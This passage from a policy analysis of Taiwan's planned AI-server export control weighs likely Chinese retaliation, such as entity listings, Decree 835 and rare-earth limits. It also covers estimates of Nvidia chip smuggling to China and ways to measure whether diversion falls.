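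The dispute with Japan was about defence, so it indicates how Beijing might retaliate, but not how strongly it feels about chips. The commerce ministry targeted mostly military bodies and companies with defence business. It said the measures affected only a minority of Japanese organisations and that ordinary trade would continue. If China took the same approach to Taiwan, it would target another group of defence companies, and perhaps one or two small technology firms.

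Listing a large server maker would be a much bigger step. The ban covers only dual-use goods, so the company could still buy ordinary cables and metal cases from China, but it would lose controlled materials and parts that contain them. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta also run large factories in China, and a ban that disrupted them would put Chinese jobs and exports at risk. A watch listing would be less risky for Beijing, because officials could decide shipment by shipment how much to hold back.

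Beijing can also punish officials. In November 2021 the Taiwan Affairs Office barred three senior Taiwanese politicians from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau, and barred companies linked to them from making money there. The economy minister or the head of the trade administration would be an obvious target for similar sanctions. China would lose nothing by imposing them, but they would make little difference to an official with no plans to visit.

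### The April 2026 rules on foreign laws

In spring 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two sets of rules that could put Taiwanese companies in a harder position. Decree 834, on supply chains, subjects foreign organisations to investigation, trade restrictions and investment bans if they disrupt supplies to Chinese companies or discriminate against them in a way that causes substantial harm, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). Decree 835 deals with foreign laws that apply outside their own territory. The State Council adopted it on 7 April and published it on 13 April, when it took effect, so sources differ on its date, according to the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC (2026).

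Under Decree 835, the justice ministry and other departments first decide whether a foreign measure is improper. They consider whether it breaks international law, whether the conduct it regulates has an adequate connection with the state claiming jurisdiction, and whether it harms China or its citizens. They may also weigh "other factors", which gives them wide discretion, as the law firm Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* points out.

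Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. The law firm Han Kun (2026), in *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, reads this as covering organisations both inside and outside China. Officials can inspect a company's premises, copy its documents and order it to change its conduct. A company that defies a formal prohibition order risks fines, limits on its trade and restrictions on its staff leaving China. Chinese customers can sue for compensation. Foreign organisations that promote or take part in the measure can also end up on a new "malicious entity list", with frozen assets and bans on trade and investment. (The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* calls this the "unreliable entity list", which is the name of an older Chinese list.)

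The justice ministry issued its first finding on 15 May, according to Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security*, and its second on 19 August, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*. Both concerned EU investigations into foreign subsidies, involving the security-equipment maker Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com. Xinhua's September review of the rules, *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026), described only these two cases. On 2 May, the commerce ministry issued a blocking order that forbade Chinese citizens and companies to comply with US sanctions on five oil refiners, but it did so under a 2021 regulation, not Decree 835.

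Using Decree 835 against Taiwan's export controls would be legally awkward for Beijing, because the decree covers measures by foreign states and Beijing denies that Taiwan is one. A formal finding against Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act would treat it as foreign law. The malicious entity list poses the same problem because it is for foreign organisations. Beijing would more likely declare the US chip rules improper and then act against Taiwanese companies that follow them, since the ban on complying with such rules applies to any organisation.

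Suppose the justice ministry made such a finding, and a Chinese internet company ordered 100 B300 servers from a Taiwanese maker with a factory near Shanghai. If the maker refused because of US rules, the customer could sue it in a Chinese court, and officials could search the factory. If it delivered, it would break US law and probably lose its supply of Nvidia chips. Under the planned control, the managers responsible could also go to prison in Taiwan. Decree 835 lets Chinese citizens and organisations apply for an exemption, which might help the maker's Chinese subsidiary, but Chinese officials would decide whether to grant it.

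Most server makers would obey Washington and Taipei, because their AI business cannot survive without Nvidia's chips. They would have good reason to move decisions about Chinese orders to Taipei and keep staff in China out of them. They might also record vaguer reasons for refusing a sale. Taiwan's trade administration should watch for this, because its officials depend on companies' files to identify buyers.

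A Taiwanese law could slightly improve a company's legal position. A company that turns down a Chinese order today has to cite US law, which Decree 835 targets. Under the planned control, it could instead cite a Taiwanese rule, which Beijing cannot easily call foreign. A Chinese court would probably reject the argument anyway.

### Taiwanese companies and engineers in China

Chinese officials can use existing tax, land, environmental and safety rules to put pressure on Taiwanese companies with factories in China. Two past cases are possible examples, though neither was about export controls. In November 2021 Chinese authorities fined companies belonging to Taiwan's Far Eastern Group, and the Taiwan Affairs Office linked the case to firms that support independence. In October 2023 Chinese state media reported tax and land-use investigations of Foxconn, whose founder was then running for president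 of Taiwan.

Officials can describe an inspection of this kind as routine, leaving the company to judge whether it was a warning. An inspection can be very expensive for a firm with a large plant in China, but local governments also lose if production stops or the owner builds its next factory in Vietnam. Such inspections would also undercut the Taiwan Affairs Office's repeated invitations to invest.

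Engineers are more exposed to a Chinese response than their employers are. China's new entry and exit regulations took effect on 15 September 2026. Before then, Alex Huang, an adviser to Taiwan's National Security Council, renewed warnings against travel to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *NSC adviser urges caution on travel to China amid new rules* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *MAC official warns of travel risks to China amid new rules* (2026) reported that Taiwan's government did not raise its official travel alert. In August, DIGITIMES's *From free flow to tight control* (2026) reported that China was preparing tighter exit controls on key technical workers, while Taiwanese investigators were looking into 17 companies accused of illegally recruiting engineers in Taiwan.

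Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could face a greater risk of enforcement or exit restrictions because Taiwanese and Chinese laws conflict, 商傳媒 reported. Wu gave no example of China stopping an engineer from leaving over chip controls. Even one such case would frighten many others and make it harder for Chinese factories and chip companies to hire the Taiwanese engineers they want.

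### Tariff preferences

The 2010 Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement between China and Taiwan lowered tariffs on several hundred products. Beijing has already withdrawn some of its concessions. It suspended them for 12 chemical products from January 2024, just before Taiwan's presidential election, and for another 134 products from June 2024, a few weeks after President Lai took office. Beijing said it did so because Taiwan kept discriminatory barriers against mainland goods. A new export control would fit that complaint quite well.

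Suspending the remaining tariff preferences would mainly hurt Taiwanese makers of machinery, textiles, chemicals and other traditional goods. It would barely affect the server industry, because most chips and computers already enter China duty-free under a World Trade Organization agreement on information technology. The 134 products that lost their preferences in 2024 made up only about 2% of Taiwan's exports. The direct effect on China would be to make imports somewhat more expensive. The political damage to China may matter more, because a general suspension would hurt small manufacturers and farmers, some of whom favour closer ties with the mainland.

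A tariff on chips and components, which dominate Taiwan's exports to China, would hurt Taiwan more. But Chinese factories need these parts, many of which go into phones and computers for export, so a tariff would raise the price of Chinese exports. This is probably China's main economic reason for restraint.

### Rare earths and other minerals

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, polishing powders and protective coatings. It introduced export controls on some of them in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October controls would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, similar to the US foreign direct product rule. China would also have reviewed exports for making advanced chips, including TSMC's, case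 by case.

China suspended the October controls as part of its trade truce with the United States, but not the April ones. So officials can still delay licences for a Taiwanese buyer, or put that buyer on the export control list, without formally reinstating the October controls.

Taiwan's economy ministry played down the danger in October 2025, saying that chipmaking used different rare earths from those China had restricted and that Taiwan bought most of its rare earth products from Japan, Europe and the United States. But a Japanese supplier may get its raw material from China. China's controls on Japanese organisations already forbid companies abroad to pass Chinese-origin dual-use goods to them, and Beijing could apply the same condition to Taiwanese chipmakers.

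Such a ban would be the most damaging trade measure on this list if China could enforce it, but it would also be among the most harmful to China itself. TSMC makes chips for much of the world's electronics industry, including Chinese companies, and a ban would give customers everywhere another reason to pay for rare earths from other countries. China seems worried about those alternative suppliers. The ten American companies it listed in June included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are both trying to build a supply outside China.

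### Military pressure

The People's Liberation Army held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taipei; in May 2024, after Lai's inauguration; and in December 2025, shortly after Washington announced a large arms sale. None of these exercises followed a Taiwanese trade measure, and in 2025 Beijing did not respond to the Huawei listing with an exercise of this size.

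China needs no legal instrument beyond an order to hold a military exercise. An exercise can delay ships and flights, unsettle investors and wear down Taiwan's armed forces. But it also uses fuel, damages China's relations with other countries and carries some risk of an accident. China's own factories rely on chips that cross the strait. A dispute over servers that China says it can do without is a poor reason to accept these drawbacks.

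The larger risk is that observers could mistake an unrelated Chinese military exercise for a response to the export controls. If the controls take effect a few days before an exercise that was already planned, a Chinese spokesperson could name them as one of several provocations. Observers should compare the exercise with earlier ones before concluding that the controls caused it.

### Buying Chinese chips instead

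Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips before Taiwan announced its plan. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

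Chinese officials appear to be rationing foreign chips, letting in some for companies that need them while reserving part of the market for Chinese suppliers. The policy has never been a complete ban. In January 2026, after Washington began to permit sales of the H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents not to let the chip in. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies.

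In their statements about Taiwan's plan, Chinese officials have stressed self-reliance and have not demanded the right to buy B300 servers. Zhu's reply in November is consistent with a government that expects to manage without them. That makes it harder for Beijing to present Taiwan's control as an intolerable loss. Chinese customs also began checking more closely for smuggled Nvidia chips in autumn 2025, according to the Financial Times, so Beijing would look inconsistent if it punished Taiwan for stopping the same trade.

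But private demand remains strong. Buyers have been paying double for B300 servers in the grey market, which they would not do if they thought Chinese chips were good enough. Officials have pushed hardest against weaker Nvidia chips, with which Chinese products can compete, and the B300 is far more powerful. An effective control would therefore matter to companies training the largest models, though much less to a city government building a data centre.

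China's computing capacity is growing so fast that smuggled servers are only a small part of it. Xinhua put the country's "smart computing power" at 2,592 EFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. That implies an increase of about 1,540 EFLOPS. If the figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the 592 chips in the Keelung case would add about 1.3 EFLOPS, less than a thousandth of that increase. The official total combines Chinese and foreign chips and doesn't measure how well they work together, so it does not prove that China can replace Nvidia.

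China could spend more on domestic chips without facing legal obstacles and with hardly any damage to its diplomatic relations. Its own companies would bear the burden, since they would have to take time to adapt software and might train models more slowly. Taiwan would lose sales over several years as Chinese buyers stopped needing Taiwanese products that they can still lawfully buy today.

### The trade truce and the case for escalation

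The truce presidents Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea in 2025 was due to end on 10 November 2026. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He did not promise a larger deal by then, though he was open to extending the truce again. China implemented the extension on 9 November by continuing to suspend certain trade measures, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Some rules on critical minerals have a separate deadline of 27 January, 商傳媒 reported.

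Taiwan is not a party to the truce, so it has no direct protection. But Beijing wants concessions from Washington, and at their September summit the two governments agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Cutting off minerals to a supplier of Nvidia and Apple would put those talks at risk. China's commerce ministry seemed to have similar risks in mind in August, when it described its measures against the US as "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations.

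Beijing still retaliated during the truce by listing American companies in June and August, but the truce seems to have limited it to measures that hurt particular companies rather than the wider economy.

There are also good reasons to expect a stronger response than in 2025. The Huawei and SMIC listing named two companies, whereas the new control would apply to every customer in China. If Taiwan faces no consequences, Japan or South Korea may find it easier to adopt something similar. Beijing also regards the plan as a political act by a party it accuses of separatism, which makes it harder for officials to treat it as a technical change. The State Council has just issued two decrees for disputes of this kind, and leaving them unused would make them less of a deterrent.

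China will probably respond with restraint. The control would mostly stop sales that US law already forbids, so its immediate effect on lawful trade with China would be small. Beijing can show displeasure with another list and save the measures that would hurt China itself for a dispute that matters more to it. This judgement would be wrong if Taiwan went much further than its ministers have indicated, for example by restricting ordinary chips for phones and cars.

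### The responses in order of likelihood

The estimates below cover the first six months after the control takes effect. They are rough judgements based on the precedents and count only actions that Beijing links to the control or that clearly follow from it.

| Response | Likelihood | Main grounds | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | Almost certain | Officials have already condemned the plan | Nothing likely |
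| More support for Chinese chips | Almost certain | The policy already exists and suits Beijing's aims | Large new approvals of Nvidia imports would suggest a slower shift |
| Listing Taiwanese companies or officials | About 60% | Cheap, routine, and possibly the answer in 2025 | Higher if Taiwan lists more large Chinese companies; lower if the control exempts many civilian buyers |
| Action against a company or engineer in China | About 25% | Easy to deny, but bad for investment | Higher after a formal Chinese finding against US chip rules, or a first exit ban on a Taiwanese engineer |
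| Suspension of more tariff preferences | About 15% | A clear precedent, but it misses the chip industry | Higher if the commerce ministry opens a new inquiry into Taiwanese trade barriers |
| Mineral limits aimed at chip or server makers | About 10% | Harmful to Taiwan, but also to China and its talks with Washington | Higher if the truce lapses, or if licences for Taiwanese buyers slow down |
| A major military exercise over the control | Below 3% | No trade measure has led to one | Higher if Chinese military spokespeople begin to mention chips |

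The estimate for companies and engineers is the least certain. If tax inspectors visit a Taiwanese factory, outsiders may not learn of it, and the company may prefer to keep quiet. Taiwan's government could learn more by asking companies to report inspections and travel problems in confidence, then comparing the numbers from before and after the control begins.

Several of these signs will be visible before Taiwan's control takes effect, because both January deadlines fall before its earliest likely start in February 2027. If China and the United States extend the truce again, the responses in the lower half of the table become less likely. If they let it lapse, Beijing could restore the October mineral controls for reasons unrelated to Taiwan, and this would affect Taiwanese chipmakers whether or not Taipei had published a notice.

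## How to tell whether diversion has fallen

At a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people have smuggled the company's powerful chips to China, ABC News reported. Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. Taiwan's government will need at least a rough estimate to tell whether a control on about $24 billion of monthly exports is working. Most available evidence covers only detected smuggling.

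### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, gives the most thorough estimate. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, measured with 8-bit numbers. An H200 counts as one and a B300 as about 2.3. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

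Epoch worked it out in two ways. First it listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases:

total smuggled = known chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

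Any estimate of the share of diversion that comes to light is close to a guess. Epoch's central value is 25%, which draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%. Epoch's own calculation gave a median total of about 530,000.

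The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added about a fifth for chips that bypass dealers, which gave a total of about 700,000. The two methods' results are close, which is reassuring, but both rely on a small body of reporting, and neither dealers nor defendants are ideal sources on how many chips are involved.

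Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, which would mean the list includes chips that were not diverted. Newer allegations, if true, would mean it also omits some that were. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report cites two people who know the executive. Some of these chips may already be on Epoch's list, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

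Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. In the first widely used one, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That figure is outdated because it predates most of the trade in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch reports that Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it through 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers switched to more powerful chips.

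Counting only documented transactions gives a small number. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about half a year, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The group says these findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

There is no published estimate of how much of this went through Taiwan. TSMC made nearly all the chips there, but a customs control can only affect goods that leave Taiwan on their way to the smuggler. Half of the computing power on Epoch's list comes from the Super Micro case, in which servers allegedly passed through Taiwan. A large share could plausibly have gone through Taiwan, but the indictment does not trace every server, so the case does not establish this. The 74 servers in the Keelung case held about 1,350 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of Epoch's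 central estimate of the total.

### Seizures and indictments

Governments can easily count seizures and indictments, but the counts may reveal little about whether diversion has fallen. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they stopped another 30. Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) points out that officials have not disclosed who made the chips in the October shipment, where it came from or where it was going. Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say whether those servers came from Taiwan or were bound for China.

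Server counts also combine different kinds of machines. The October servers were worth about $400,000 each, more than twice as much as the June ones, so the October seizure may have contained more computing power despite having fewer servers. A government should publish the number and model of the chips.

A new law also leads to seizures because it makes more shipments illegal. Malaysia began requiring permits to ship US-origin AI chips in 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), and its officers could then stop shipments that lacked one. If Taiwan's control begins in 2027, seizures and export prosecutions will rise from almost nothing, whether or not diversion falls.

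The table shows two ways the next few years could go. In both, customs initially stops 5% of the servers that smugglers try to send.

| | Before the control | Diversion falls | Diversion rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers smugglers try to send | 1,000 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Share that customs stops | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Servers seized | 50 | 120 | 150 |
| Servers that reach China | 950 | 480 | 1,350 |

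Seizures more than double in both the middle and last columns. In the middle column, better checks stop more servers and deter some smugglers, so about half as many servers get through. In the last column, customs also improves, but smuggling grows faster. A minister could not distinguish the two cases from seizure figures alone, and a drop in seizures would be just as ambiguous.

Indictments also come after a delay. US prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over Super Micro servers shipped in 2024 and 2025. Taiwan should therefore record each case by shipment date and expect the figures for any year to keep growing for two or three years.

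### Taiwan's exports of servers by destination

Monthly export figures cover all declared trade, but they don't show whether machines later went on to China. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase came while Malaysia was building data centres and buyers were rushing to take delivery before the AI Diffusion Rule.

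Officials can narrow this down by comparing the power that exported servers would need with the data-centre capacity of the destination country. If the $1.87 billion had all gone on eight-chip servers at half a million dollars each, it would have bought about 3,700, which would draw more than 50 megawatts, excluding cooling. Grunewald applies the same test to a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. Those would have needed more than 100 megawatts in a country with a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total. The test works best for large flows into small countries and would not detect 74 servers sent through Japan.

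Another method is to compare two countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to lie when goods leave Malaysia than when they enter China, so smuggling would produce a gap like this. Lawful trade can also produce one, because customs services usually record imports by country of origin. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. The gap still needs explaining, and Taiwan's trade administration could calculate the equivalent figures for its own main destinations.

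These figures will be especially hard to interpret in 2027, because the new US licence requirement and Nvidia's halt on shipments will probably cut Taiwan's server exports to Southeast Asia even if Taipei does nothing. Exports to Japan, a destination for which the US requires no licence, may be more informative. If they jump while exports to Malaysia fall, smugglers may have changed routes, although Japan's own data centre construction could also explain the jump.

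### Resale prices in China

If a control makes chips harder to smuggle, dealers in China should charge more for them. Epoch reports that resale prices have been one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and the B300 servers that sold for $1 million in May 2026 were at the top of that range. Prices are attractive as a measure because they respond within weeks and reflect smuggling that officials have not noticed.

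Grey-market prices also reflect other changes in the market. They rise when Chinese companies want more computing power, and they fall when a newer chip comes out, when Huawei improves its products or when Washington and Beijing allow legal chip sales. In July 2025 the US lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip, and grey-market demand seemed to drop. Then China restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch could not tell whether the grey market had recovered.

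In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 and related chips that Washington had licensed for China, according to a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the price of smuggled H200s rises in early 2027, the loss of legal supply will be as good an explanation as Taiwan's export controls.

The number of dealers helps show why prices have risen. A higher price with fewer dealers and longer waits suggests that supply has shrunk, while a higher price with more dealers suggests that demand has grown. Investigators would need to ask the same dealers about the same models every month and compare each quote with the lawful price outside China. However, a quote does not show that a sale took place, and some dealers advertise chips they do not have.

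### Servers missing at inspections

Inspections directly test whether servers are where the buyer said they would be, but a missing server has not necessarily gone to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company at the US government's request. It later said it had accounted for substantially all the rest by visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many chips it found there. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

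Nvidia was auditing chips it had sold, so it had an interest in finding them. An outside inspector's count would have been more convincing. Inspectors can also count too many servers if the buyer sets out dummies, as alleged in the Super Micro case.

Inspectors usually visit buyers who already look suspicious, so the share of servers they find missing is a poor estimate of the share missing overall. Choosing servers at random would correct this. Suppose Taiwan exports 20,000 AI servers to a region in a year, and officials choose 400 at random and ask to see them running. If 8 are missing, the best estimate is that 2% of all the servers, or 400 of the 20,000, are missing. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between about 170 and 780.

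A drop from 8 missing servers to 4 the next year could easily be luck, so it would be weak evidence that diversion had halved. With 2,000 checks a year, a fall from 40 missing servers to 20 would be much stronger evidence. Few governments could afford that many visits abroad, but location verification could make 2,000 checks feasible, because inspectors would visit only the servers that failed to reply.

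If the ministry could use only one measure, random checks would be better than seizure counts, but they require foreign governments to cooperate. The law that Malaysia is considering would make that cooperation easier to get.

### How much a fall would matter

Smuggling is one of several ways for Chinese companies to get computing power, and they can replace some of what they lose.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Period |
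|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total through 2025 |
| Licensed H200s in mainland China | About 40,000 | December 2025 to November 2026 |
| Huawei chips | 880,000 | Production in 2026 |
| Computing power rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | May 2026 |

The rows cover different periods, so they can't be added together. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analysis started from demand instead of supply and reached almost the same figure, though its author acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong.

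Licensed sales have been small. The first H200s reached China in August 2026, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough for about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. That is about twice Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 chips, and the requirement to keep most chips outside the mainland may explain the difference. Nvidia has left licensed sales to China out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

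Huawei's chips are a much larger source. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's current products, so the 1.5 million amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate for rented capacity is the least certain. The range in the table comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). The upper figure is all the capacity King thinks cloud companies have available to rent, so it is a ceiling and not a forecast. The lower figure is based on reported deals. In one, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Those chips have about 25 times the computing power of the servers diverted in the Keelung case, and they never had to enter China.

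If new controls halved smuggling from its 2025 rate of 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, Chinese companies would lose 240,000 a year, or about 9% of ChinaTalk's total. They could make up the loss with seven more deals the size of Tencent's. Under the US rental rule of November 2026, however, deals that size now need a licence, since Tencent's is about 45 times the limit for an unlicensed data centre. A Taiwanese control will therefore matter much more if Washington enforces that rule.

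However, total computing power is a poor guide to the military risk. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced would fill only seven servers, but most of the institutions that bought them have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A weapons laboratory may need very few chips and may be unwilling to run its work on a foreign company's computers, so diversion could fall by 90% without affecting such a buyer.

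### Whether tighter controls slow Chinese AI

Computing power is so scarce in China that a company that loses a smuggled server cannot simply order a Chinese one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had projected about the same share even if Huawei made two million chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Writers who visited Chinese AI companies in spring 2026 also had the impression that computing power was scarce. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages are holding the companies back.

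Part of Huawei's output also depended on TSMC's dies and South Korean memory. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. A Taiwanese control that covered unpackaged dies would make it harder for Huawei to replenish that stockpile, so it could reduce the supply of Chinese-made chips as well as smuggled ones.

People who think controls do little can point to Alibaba and ByteDance, which have worked around them by training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Carnegie. Others argue that controls give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. As those companies adapt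 their software to Huawei's chips, they become less likely to return to Nvidia. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 86% of a $67 billion home market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

The revenue figures show that demand for Huawei's chips has grown, but supply shortages, mainly of high-bandwidth memory, limit its production. Chinese factories can barely keep up with existing orders, and more orders cannot quickly raise output. Epoch estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Beijing was already steering companies towards Chinese chips, so a Taiwanese control would add only slightly to the pressure to buy them.

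The argument about domestic production is stronger over a longer period, because profits earned now can fund new factories. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. However, it expects Nvidia to get far more computing power from each gigabyte, and Chinese factories to remain short of advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030. On this evidence, less diversion would slow Chinese AI modestly for the next few years, and would most affect companies that train big models and cannot rent computing power abroad. If Chinese memory production grows faster than Epoch expects, the effect will wear off sooner.
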